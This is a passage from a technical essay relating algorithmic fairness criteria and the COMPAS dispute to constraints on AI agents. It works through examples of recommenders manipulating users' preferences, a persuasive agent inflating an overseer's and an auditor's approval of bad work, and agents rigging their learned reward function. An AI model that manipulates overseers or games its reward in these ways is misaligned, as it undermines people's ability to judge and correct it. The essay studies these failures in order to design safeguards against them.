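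Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows this pattern. They trained networks on data from the 1994 US census to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. An adversary tried to recover each person's sex from the network's representation. In the table, the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much, and the last column is calculated from that gap using the theorem.

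| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Removing most of the gap raised the overall error by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap, so the training method probably caused most of that increase. The errors were also far above the theoretical minimum throughout.

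### When independence costs nothing

The theorem's minimum is zero when both groups repay at the same rate. Independence can still reduce accuracy in that case if the lender knows more about one group. Suppose 40% of each group would repay, and the lender can identify the good borrowers in group a but can't distinguish good from bad in group b. Its most accurate policy is to approve the 40% of group a who would repay and nobody in group b. The most accurate way to equalize approval rates is to also approve 40% of group b at random, which raises that group's error rate from 40% to 48%.

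Independence can also be satisfied without reducing accuracy when the two groups' repayment rates differ. If no applicant in either group seems to have a better than even chance of repaying, refusing everyone is the most accurate policy, and it also satisfies independence.

The loss in performance also depends on the fairness criterion. A perfect predictor satisfies separation, which requires equal error rates, whatever the repayment rates are. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that independence tends to reduce accuracy, while matching error rates often reduces it little or not at all. Combining criteria can reduce accuracy more. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) imposed four criteria at once, allowing a gap of 0.05 on each, and found that even an idealized oracle method lost accuracy.

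### Recent measurements

The measured loss of accuracy varies widely. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group-specific cut-offs to already trained models in eight evaluations, including lending, healthcare and criminal justice. Two models lost 14.8 and 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and a third lost 1.0, though the gap between groups fell by 96% to 97% in all three. On census income data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among American defendants, the loss was at most 3.5 points.

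These figures probably reflect more than the independence constraint. Narla's cut-offs maximized balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on positive and negative cases, so part of the loss may come from switching to that goal. The intervention didn't always improve fairness. It reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data.

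Accuracy sometimes falls only slightly because the constraint is weak. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a penalty lowered accuracy on COMPAS from 68.1% to 67.8%, a drop within the experiment's margin of error. But it only reduced the fairness gap from 0.171 to 0.132, leaving more than three quarters of it.

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) reports this for property tax assessments and cites other studies that achieved it by collecting more data or correcting biased data. The theorem allows this, because a model that is not yet the best possible can improve in both respects. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how close a designer can get to the best available trade-offs with limited data. They find that limited data affects groups unequally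 and work out how many samples to collect from each.

### Accuracy against biased labels

All these performance losses are measured by counting a decision as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 people in each group would repay, but the records list 30 of the good borrowers in group b as defaulters, perhaps because past lenders treated late payments more strictly in that group. The recorded repayment rates are then 0.6 and 0.3, as in the first example. A lender that approves exactly the 60 good borrowers in each group makes no mistakes and satisfies independence, but its decisions disagree with the records for 30 people in group b, so the whole apparent loss from independence comes from errors in the records.

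*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier researchers who made this objection. They called the trade-off a false notion when the test data are as biased as the training data. When they simulated unbiased labels, fairness and accuracy rose together.

The objection applies only if the labels are wrong. If group b defaults more often because discrimination has left its members with lower incomes, the records may be accurate even though the situation is unjust. Equalizing approval rates would then mean approving more people who default or rejecting more people who would repay. Society may decide to accept these outcomes, but better labels would not prevent them.

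Biased labels can also distort measurements of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted the labels of a dataset of face photographs and compared how well a model outlined parts of the image for different groups. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured with the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The independence criterion avoids this problem because it compares only decisions and groups, though the labels still affect how much performance a lender appears to lose by satisfying it.

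The return may be a faulty measure of an agent's performance. A recommender that stops narrowing its readers' tastes loses clicks, but it was getting some of those clicks only because it had narrowed their tastes.

### The counterpart for an agent

The theorem about lenders has a counterpart for influence constraints. What follows is a derivation, not a published result. Suppose part of the agent's return depends only on Z, and call it f(Z). The constraint requires Z to have the same distribution under the trained policy π as under the baseline π₀. The average of f(Z) depends only on that distribution, so

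E_π[f(Z)] = E_π₀[f(Z)].

However capable the agent is, it cannot raise this part of its return above the baseline value.

If the designer instead allows a total variation distance of up to ε between the two distributions, then

E_π[f(Z)] − E_π₀[f(Z)] ≤ ε × (max f − min f).

This is because the agent can move at most a share ε of the probability between values of Z. At best, it moves all of that share from the least rewarding value to the most rewarding one.

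For example, suppose advertisers pay a news site $10 for each reader with narrow tastes and nothing for other readers. Under the baseline, 10% of readers have narrow tastes, so the site earns $1 per reader. If the trained policy raises that share to 60%, the site earns $6 per reader. The total variation distance is 0.5 and the payments range from $0 to $10, so the bound allows a gain of at most $5, which equals the site's actual gain. With ε = 0.05, the site could earn at most $1.50 per reader.

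A small ε protects the average more than it protects each reader. In this example, the agent can still completely change the tastes of 5 readers in 100, and its best choice would be the readers who are easiest to change. The vulnerable users in the experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues made up 2% of the total, so an agent could completely change the tastes of all of them without exceeding this limit.

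The bound does not cover rewards that depend on Z together with the agent's actions. Suppose the readers of the site in the earlier example, who are split evenly between sport and politics and never change their tastes, click only on their favourite subject. A baseline that shows everyone five articles on each subject gets five clicks per reader. An agent that shows each reader ten articles on their favourite subject gets ten clicks per reader without changing Z, so the constraint does not reduce its performance.

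### When the useful outcome is a change in Z

At the other extreme, the constraint can stop the agent from doing any of its job. Suppose a designer worried about manipulation protects all of a pupil's beliefs, including knowledge of fractions. Without the constraint, an AI tutor would raise the pass rate on a fractions test from 20% to 70%. An exact constraint holds the pass rate at 20%. Allowing a total variation distance of 0.05 raises the limit to 25%, however good the tutor is.

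In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but exercise energizes her, and then she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. A strict independence constraint forbids the nudge because it changes how she evaluates the trainer.

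A narrower definition of Z would help the tutor. The designer could include the pupil's political opinions in Z and leave out their knowledge of fractions. Narrowing Z is harder for Diana's trainer, because her attitude to exercise is both what the trainer should improve and what it might manipulate.

### Paying the penalty

Under a penalty, unlike a constraint, an agent can still do what is penalized if it gains enough, as the news recommender did earlier when λ was below 13. If the advertisers' agent is penalized λ dollars per reader for each unit of total variation distance, its threshold is 10, the dollars advertisers pay for each reader with narrow tastes. By the bound above, a λ greater than the range of f always removes the gain that comes from Z alone.

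Fairness penalties have a similar limit, and there the designer can work it out in advance. Sharma and colleagues prove that the weight on the approval gap never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population to reach exact parity, because each wrong decision counts as only one error. If a group makes up half of the applicants, changing the decision for 1% of the group adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

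An agent's gains have no such natural limit, because they can accumulate over time. Serving scandal costs the recommender from the earlier example one click a day for ten days and then brings three extra clicks a day. Over H days, with H greater than 10, its gain is

3(H − 10) − 10 = 3H − 40.

Suppose the designer penalizes the agent once, by 300 clicks, for narrowing a reader's tastes. An agent that plans up to 113 days ahead leaves the reader's tastes alone, but one that plans 114 days ahead accepts the penalty and serves scandal. Over a year, scandal would bring 1,055 extra clicks. A 100-day test would therefore not show what the agent would do over a year.

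Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of problems in which a person has two ways of evaluating the agent and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the agent's average reward per step is higher after the switch than it could be without it, then influencing the person is optimal whenever the agent plans far enough ahead. A one-off penalty does not change this, because its effect on the average shrinks towards zero over time.

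A penalty that continues for as long as the reader's tastes stay narrow can change the recommender's choice. If the penalty is at least three clicks a day, showing scandal never makes up for its initial losses, however far ahead the recommender plans. But to set the penalty, the designer needs to know how many clicks a day the recommender gains from narrower tastes, and that may depend on how skilfully it exploits them.

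Penalties and constraints also give a designer different kinds of control. In the fairness setting that Sharma and colleagues study, every classifier that is as accurate as possible for its approval gap also minimizes error plus some multiple of that gap. Applicants' chances of repaying vary gradually, so raising the penalty closes the gap little by little. The advertisers' agent instead switches from full influence to none at λ = 10. A limit of ε = 0.05 would give an intermediate result that no penalty of this form reliably produces.

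Either method involves deciding how much performance to give up. In *Consider the Alternatives*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) propose making this decision explicit in fairness by setting an exchange rate, where one unit of accuracy is worth γ units of fairness. They reject a classifier if a fairer one is available and the loss of accuracy is acceptable at that rate. They also argue that accuracy shouldn't always come first, because in very biased data every accurate model may be unfair. Designers of influence penalties would need a similar exchange rate, for example between clicks and changes in people's opinions.

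### Penalizing preference shifts in a simulated recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in a simulation. Each user's preferences and each item the system can recommend are points on a circle. Engagement is highest when the recommended item is at the same point as the user's preferences. At two places on the circle, users choose more predictably, which makes them easier to satisfy. With random recommendations, most users drift towards one of these places. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove them to the other, where users are even more predictable.

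The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways:

- by the users' preferences at the time, which gives ordinary engagement
- by their initial preferences
- by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations, which the researchers call "natural"

The penalty subtracts part of the difference between the first score and each of the other two. With a weight of one third on each difference, the penalized objective equals the average of the three scores. The combined score in the table is their sum. The first two columns of results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

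| Items scored by | Ordinary training | With penalty | Ordinary training, learned user model | With penalty, learned user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |

The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and more than doubled the combined score. Without the penalty, users became engaged with items that, on average, had no appeal to them at the start. The increase in the combined score is not surprising, since the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it. But the penalized recommender would still have a higher combined score if, instead of all three scores being weighted equally, the other two each counted only a fifth as much as engagement.

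A real company would not know how its users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model of the users on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, and trained recommenders on this model. The last two columns show how these recommenders performed with the original simulated users. The penalty worked almost as well and reduced engagement by only 14%, partly because ordinary training achieved less engagement when it used the learned model.

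The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it gave the manipulative one, which was trained on it without the penalty, a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized recommender was 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

Unlike the coin construction, the penalty checks whether the items would also have suited other preferences, so it can be zero even when preferences change. It can even become a bonus. The penalized recommender's items suited users' initial preferences better than their current preferences (6.21 versus 5.28), and this difference raised its objective.

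The penalty increased engagement from 5.71 to 6.20 for recommenders that looked only one step ahead. Such recommenders do not maximize long-term engagement, so changing their objective can happen to increase it, much as a fairness constraint can improve a flawed classifier.

These figures are weak evidence of how much performance a real site would lose under the constraint. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate users, and they assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. Real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

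### Doing nothing and approving nobody

The strictest option is to forbid all influence, as the hard constraint called "constrained real-time reward" does in Carroll et al. (2024).

The paper works through five small examples. In four of them, including Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise, the best permitted policy is to do nothing. In the fifth, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait, and clickbait makes users lose trust in the recommender. The best permitted policy is to show news, which the paper treats as the recommender's default behaviour.

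This outcome is largely due to how simple the examples are. In each, the agent has only two or three actions, and every action except the default can change the person's state of mind. The constraint rules those out, leaving only the default. The examples prove that the constraint can reduce an agent to inaction, but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also judge the resulting behaviour desirable in three of the examples and roughly acceptable in the other two. They object that such an agent may be useless, not that it would do harm.

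An agent that does nothing resembles a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. Approving nobody satisfies independence perfectly, but in the first example it led to 90 errors when only 30 were necessary. It is the best a lender can do only in special cases, such as when group membership determines the outcome, so that everyone in group a repays and everyone in group b defaults. Under independence, the two error rates must then sum to at least 1, and approving nobody achieves that. Similarly, if an agent's return depends only on Z, no permitted policy earns more than the baseline.

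A lender usually has better options, since it can pick the strongest applicants within each group. An agent's baseline is fixed, so it needs useful actions that don't affect Z, such as showing sport to readers who already prefer it. The more Z includes, the fewer of these actions there are. If Z covers everything a person believes, even an accurate weather forecast violates the constraint.

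## Which independence requirements can hold at the same time?

When two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender's decisions can satisfy only one of independence, separation and sufficiency, except in a few extreme cases. The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who approves or rejects an AI agent's work. If training makes the agent better at its job, some feature of the overseer's decisions has to change, and penalizing the wrong feature will discourage good work.

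### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a lender approves a share t of the people in a group who would repay and a share f of those who would default. If p is the group's base rate, its approval rate is

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Separation requires t and f to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the approval rates also differ unless t = f. Independence and separation can then both hold only for a useless decision that approves good and bad borrowers equally often.

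Now let r be the repayment rate among approved applicants, s the rate among refused applicants and q the approval rate. The base rate is a weighted average of r and s:

p = rq + s(1 − q).

Under sufficiency, each prediction has the same outcome rate in both groups, and independence makes each prediction equally common in both. Together, these rates and frequencies determine a group's base rate, so the two base rates would have to be equal. Independence and sufficiency therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ, even for a perfect predictor.

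To compare separation with sufficiency, it helps to use odds, the number of people who would repay divided by the number who would default:

approved: (t/f) × p/(1 − p),
refused: ((1 − t)/(1 − f)) × p/(1 − p).

If t and f are the same in both groups but p is not, each of the two odds differs between the groups unless it is zero or infinite. Both odds can therefore match only for a perfect predictor, with t = 1 and f = 0, or a perfectly reversed one, with t = 0 and f = 1, which refuses every good borrower and approves every defaulter.

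The lender in the opening example satisfied separation. Because the base rates were 50% and 20%, its decisions could not satisfy either of the other two criteria.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the evidence. In the table, scores above 4 count as higher risk, as they did in ProPublica's analysis. The positive decision here is a higher-risk label, which harms the defendant.

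| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated higher-risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated lower-risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those rated lower-risk | 35% | 29% |

The 35% in the first row and both figures in the last row follow from the error rates and the groups' reoffending rates (51% and 39%).

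ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows, which show that separation failed badly. Northpointe replied with the fourth row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both races. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the test as its customers, mainly judges, would see it, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge who sees a rating wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be rated higher-risk anyway.

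*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data that inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the shares in the last two rows, but it had little effect on the error rates, because each error rate covers only people with the same outcome.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were connected. If PPV is the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated higher-risk and FNR the share of reoffenders rated lower-risk, then

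FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is the same for both races and p is not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across races. If only the false positive rate were equalized, with PPV held at the white defendants' 59%, COMPAS would miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% in the table. Chouldechova suggests that in at least some cases it may be better to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

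Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for both groups' reoffenders, and the same average score for both groups' non-reoffenders. Their argument is easy to follow with 100 defendants from each group, of whom 51 and 39 will reoffend. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders. If x is the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will, then

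49x + 51y = 51,
61x + 39y = 39.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions, such as giving everyone the same score. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing the algorithm with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

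Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, partly reconciled calibration with equal error rates by requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions based on it. The lender from the opening example can meet both requirements by using the repayment rates in each group as calibrated scores: 0.8 for approved and 0.2 for refused applicants in group a, and 0.5 and about 0.06 in group b. Approving everyone who scores at least 0.5 then reproduces the lender's decisions, which have equal error rates.

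This would not work for the same decisions with a cut-off of 0.6, because the approved applicants in group b repay only half the time. Approval still means different things in the two groups. But Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method can remove the differences in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated.

### How close can a lender get?

The theorems forbid exact equality, which few people need in practice. Suppose 50% of group a and 40% of group b would repay, and a lender makes these decisions:

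| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 80% | 75% |
| Would-be defaulters approved | 20% | 15% |
| Repayment rate among approved | 80% | 77% |
| Repayment rate among refused | 20% | 16% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 39% |

In every row except the last, the groups differ by at most five percentage points. Separation and sufficiency both hold approximately because small differences in the error rates offset the difference in base rates, but independence fails by 11 points.

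Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested how often such compromises exist in real data. They used five datasets on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. For each combination, an optimizer searched for a selection of people that kept the two error rates and PPV nearly equal across groups without lowering PPV. It succeeded in 29 of the 32 cases. They report that a five-point margin was enough for base-rate gaps of up to ten points, and sometimes twenty.

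The size of the gap mattered, but so did how close the base rates were to 50%. In one Ukrainian exam, rural and urban students had base rates of 27% and 9%, and no selection worked. In American data on travel time to work, racial groups' base rates differed by up to 21 points but were closer to 50%, and selection rates from 5% to 55% worked. Greater accuracy also helped.

These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a lender could find them. The optimizer was given everyone's true outcome, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that makes such selections. They also compared groups only on how often positive decisions were correct, whereas sufficiency covers negative decisions too.

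The compromises stop being possible as the allowed margin shrinks. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier can satisfy separation and sufficiency to within a very small margin only if it is almost always right, almost always wrong, or applied to groups with nearly equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for scores. The experiments are consistent with both theorems because a five-point margin is large compared with a ten-point gap.

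*Embracing Contradiction* argues that designers should keep measuring criteria that conflict and decide how much inconsistency to accept. One reason it gives is that a model trained on a single measure tends to exploit that measure's weaknesses. For an AI agent, however, base rates may differ far too much for a small margin of inconsistency to help.

### When the decision is an overseer's verdict

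The following comparison is a derivation, not a published result. As in the coin construction, the group is the policy that did the work. The outcome is the work's true quality, Q, and the decision is whether an overseer approves it. The overseer approves 90% of good work and 20% of bad work.

Under the baseline policy, 30% of the work is good. Training can produce either an honest agent or a persuasive one. The honest agent does good work 80% of the time and does not influence the overseer's judgment. The persuasive agent does no better work than the baseline, but presents it so well that the overseer approves 60% of the bad work.

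| | Baseline | Honest agent | Persuasive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Good work approved | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad work approved | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Approved overall | 41% | 76% | 69% |
| Good work, among approved | 66% | 95% | 39% |
| Good work, among rejected | 5% | 33% | 10% |

Independence requires the approval rate to stay at 41%, so both agents violate it. The honest agent changes the rate by 35 points and the persuasive agent by 28, so a penalty on these changes would penalize the honest agent more.

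As long as the overseer judges work the same way, the approval rate is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the share of good work. The rate can stay at 41% only if that share stays at 30%, so the constraint rules out any improvement. The constraint would allow improvement if the overseer approved good and bad work equally often, but then the verdicts would be useless. The honest agent could also comply by getting the overseer to reject more than half of its good work, but the designer doesn't want that.

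Separation requires the overseer to approve work of the same quality at the same rate, whichever policy produced it. The honest agent meets this requirement, but the persuasive agent fails it because it raises approval of bad work from 20% to 60%.

Sufficiency requires that work with a given verdict be equally likely to be good under every policy. The honest agent violates this because 95% of its approved work is good, instead of 66%. Rejection also becomes a weaker sign of bad work, since a third of rejected work is now good. But these changes happen because the agent does better work, so they are no reason to penalize it.

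A designer might try a one-sided version of sufficiency, which requires only that approved work be good at least as often as before. The persuasive agent would fail, but a more capable manipulator could pass. Suppose an agent does good work 80% of the time and also gets 60% of its bad work approved. The overseer approves 84% of its work, and 86% of that approved work is good, compared with 66% at baseline. The agent would pass even though it has tripled the overseer's rate of approving bad work.

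A five-point margin would not resolve the conflict either. The base rates, 30% and 80%, are 50 points apart, and this overseer makes too many mistakes for small adjustments to close the gap. The agent's base rate also moves further from the baseline's as the agent improves.

### What separation can miss or wrongly flag

Separation fits the problem best, but it can still flag an agent that has not influenced the overseer. Suppose 70 of every 100 pieces of work from the baseline are bad. Of these, 60 have obvious errors and 10 have subtle ones. The overseer approves 10% of the work with obvious errors and 80% of the work with subtle errors, so it approves 14 of the 70 bad pieces, or 20%. A trained agent avoids 50 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, which leaves 20 bad pieces. The overseer now approves 9 of those 20, or 45%, even though the overseer has not changed.

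The remedy is to compare work with the same kind of error, which requires measuring Q in more detail than good or bad. Fairness researchers do something similar when they check whether a gap in error rates reflects other differences between the groups. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

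An agent can also violate separation by improving the overseer's judgment. If the agent explains its work so clearly that approval of bad work falls from 20% to 5%, the verdicts depend on the agent's policy, which separation forbids. A designer could penalize only increases in the approval of bad work, but this would miss any harm the agent might do to the overseer's judgment of good work.

The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of Q that the agent does not influence. The overseer's own verdict cannot serve as this measure, because separation would then hold automatically. A second reviewer helps only if the agent does not persuade them too.

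Suppose an auditor re-examines 100 pieces of the persuasive agent's work. The overseer approved 27 of the 30 good pieces and 42 of the 70 bad ones. The auditor judges the good pieces correctly but mistakes 35 of the 42 approved bad pieces for good work. The auditor therefore records 65 good pieces, 62 of them approved, and 35 bad pieces, 7 of them approved. The overseer appears to approve 95% of good work and 20% of bad work, and the manipulation looks like a real rise in quality from 30% to 65%.

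Biased labels cause the same problem in fairness. COMPAS data record who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that a fairness test may mislead if offenders from different groups are caught at different rates. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a tool for assessing the risk of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people report non-white families to the abuse hotline at a much higher rate than white families.

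Errors in the record can be a worse problem for agents. Police practices and hotline calls existed before the model that learned from them, but an agent trained on approval can gain reward by causing the errors itself, and whatever misleads the overseer may well mislead the auditor. Hidden tests can provide an independent measure of whether a computer program works, but such a measure is much harder to find for advice on a controversial question.

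Even a perfect audit becomes less informative as the agent improves, because it finds fewer pieces of bad work. If 20% of the agent's work is bad, an audit of 100 pieces finds about 20 bad ones. If the approval rate for bad work is also 20%, an estimate from those 20 pieces has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so an increase in the approval rate to 30% could easily go unnoticed.

### Learning a reward function without controlling the answer

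An overseer's verdicts can also teach an agent what to aim for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it. Such an agent should be able to learn from feedback without choosing what the feedback will teach it. The paper defines two properties intended to capture this requirement.

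A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of everything that has happened, the history h. It is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from learning facts about the world. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect which evidence it sees, and therefore what it believes about μ, but not which reward function is right in a given environment.

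A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn. This means that, at any point, the average over all the ways events might unfold is the same for every policy. Otherwise, the process is riggable.

Their main example is a child choosing between careers in banking and medicine, who adopts whichever career the first parent asked recommends. A banker's reward is easier to earn, at 10 compared with 1 for a doctor. What the child can do depends on what the parents would say:

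- If the parents always agree, with either answer equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, regardless of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
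- If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that cannot affect the facts cannot shift the average. The converse is false, as the second case shows, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same average reward function after each history as some uninfluenceable process, possibly one with a larger set of environments. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour.

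That theorem offers only limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In the second case, if both parents would say banker, the equivalent reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, a reward neither parent recommended.

An unriggable process can also allow obvious manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The reward functions for a white win and a black win each still have a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

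Riggable processes can have even worse results. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by one point whichever career is right. In the third case, the child still asks her and earns 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. The child chooses an action that is worse under both reward functions in order to select the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases on a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, which used the reward function it would have learned by following a default policy of going straight to the mother. This default policy made the mother's answer the correct one.

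| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wasted several steps visiting the mother for an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents, because either one's answer would have made the less rewarding career the chosen one. It took the banker's money without the career ever being formally decided. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, although only the mother's answer counted.

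### Applying the properties to an overseer

Both properties resemble fairness criteria, though this comparison, too, is a derivation. Unriggability is a form of independence because the learned reward function does not, on average, depend on the policy. It has the same weakness, since an agent can leave an average unchanged while deciding every individual case. Uninfluenceability resembles separation, with the facts about the world in place of the true outcome, because the reward function does not depend on the policy given those facts.

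Separation and independence conflict over the overseer's verdicts because the policy changes the quality of the work. But the agent cannot change which environment it started in, so the facts about the world have the same distribution under every policy. This corresponds to the case of equal base rates, where the fairness conflict disappears. An uninfluenceable process can therefore satisfy both kinds of requirement.

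A designer can require independence for the overseer's standards and separation for the verdicts. The honest agent satisfies both requirements. It earns more approval because its work meets the same standards more often, and it may learn those standards from the verdicts.

We can test the overseer's standards by showing the overseer the same set of finished work after a period with the trained agent and after a period with the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* similarly suggests comparing choices in one fixed situation. If the overseer approves more of the bad samples after working with the trained agent, the agent has changed how the overseer judges. But an agent could pass this test by hiding the faults in each new piece of work while leaving the overseer's general standards unchanged. Detecting that still requires an independent measure of quality.

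The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, at least in theory. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing this if the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

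However, this also limits what people can teach the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging must settle a great deal in advance. Suppose an overseer sees the agent's work and wants to correct an important omission in the original standard. An uninfluenceable process can use the correction only as evidence of something that was already true, such as what the overseer would have wanted with more time to think. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that future research look for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to change.

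## Which influence should be allowed, and compared with what?

Teaching people and deceiving them both change what they believe, so a penalty on changed beliefs discourages both. To discourage only deception, a designer has to specify which ways of influencing the protected component Z are acceptable, and what would count as leaving Z alone. Fairness researchers faced a similar problem with race and sex, and many of them responded by defining fairness in causal terms. Causal definitions can express the distinctions a designer wants, but applying them requires information that experiments often can't provide and value judgments that data can't replace.

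### Identical data, different causes

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* compares two imaginary worlds that look the same in the data. Let G be 1 or −1 for the two groups, and let Y be 1 for people who would repay a loan and −1 for those who would default.

In one hypothetical world, 88% of one group would repay a loan but only 12% of the other would. A person's financial record X₂ is Y (whether they would repay) plus random noise, so it depends on their group G only through repayment. The most accurate score is G + X₂, which adds or subtracts a point depending on the person's group and looks like racial profiling.

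In the other world, a person's chance of repaying depends only on their wealth X₃, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is X₃, which uses no information about race.

In the world with financial records, the log-odds of repayment are 2G before the lender sees the record, and the record adds 2X₂, giving 2(G + X₂). In the world with wealth, the log-odds are 2X₃, and wealth has the same distribution as G + X₂ within each group. Score, group and outcome therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so any test based only on these three must give the same result for both scores.

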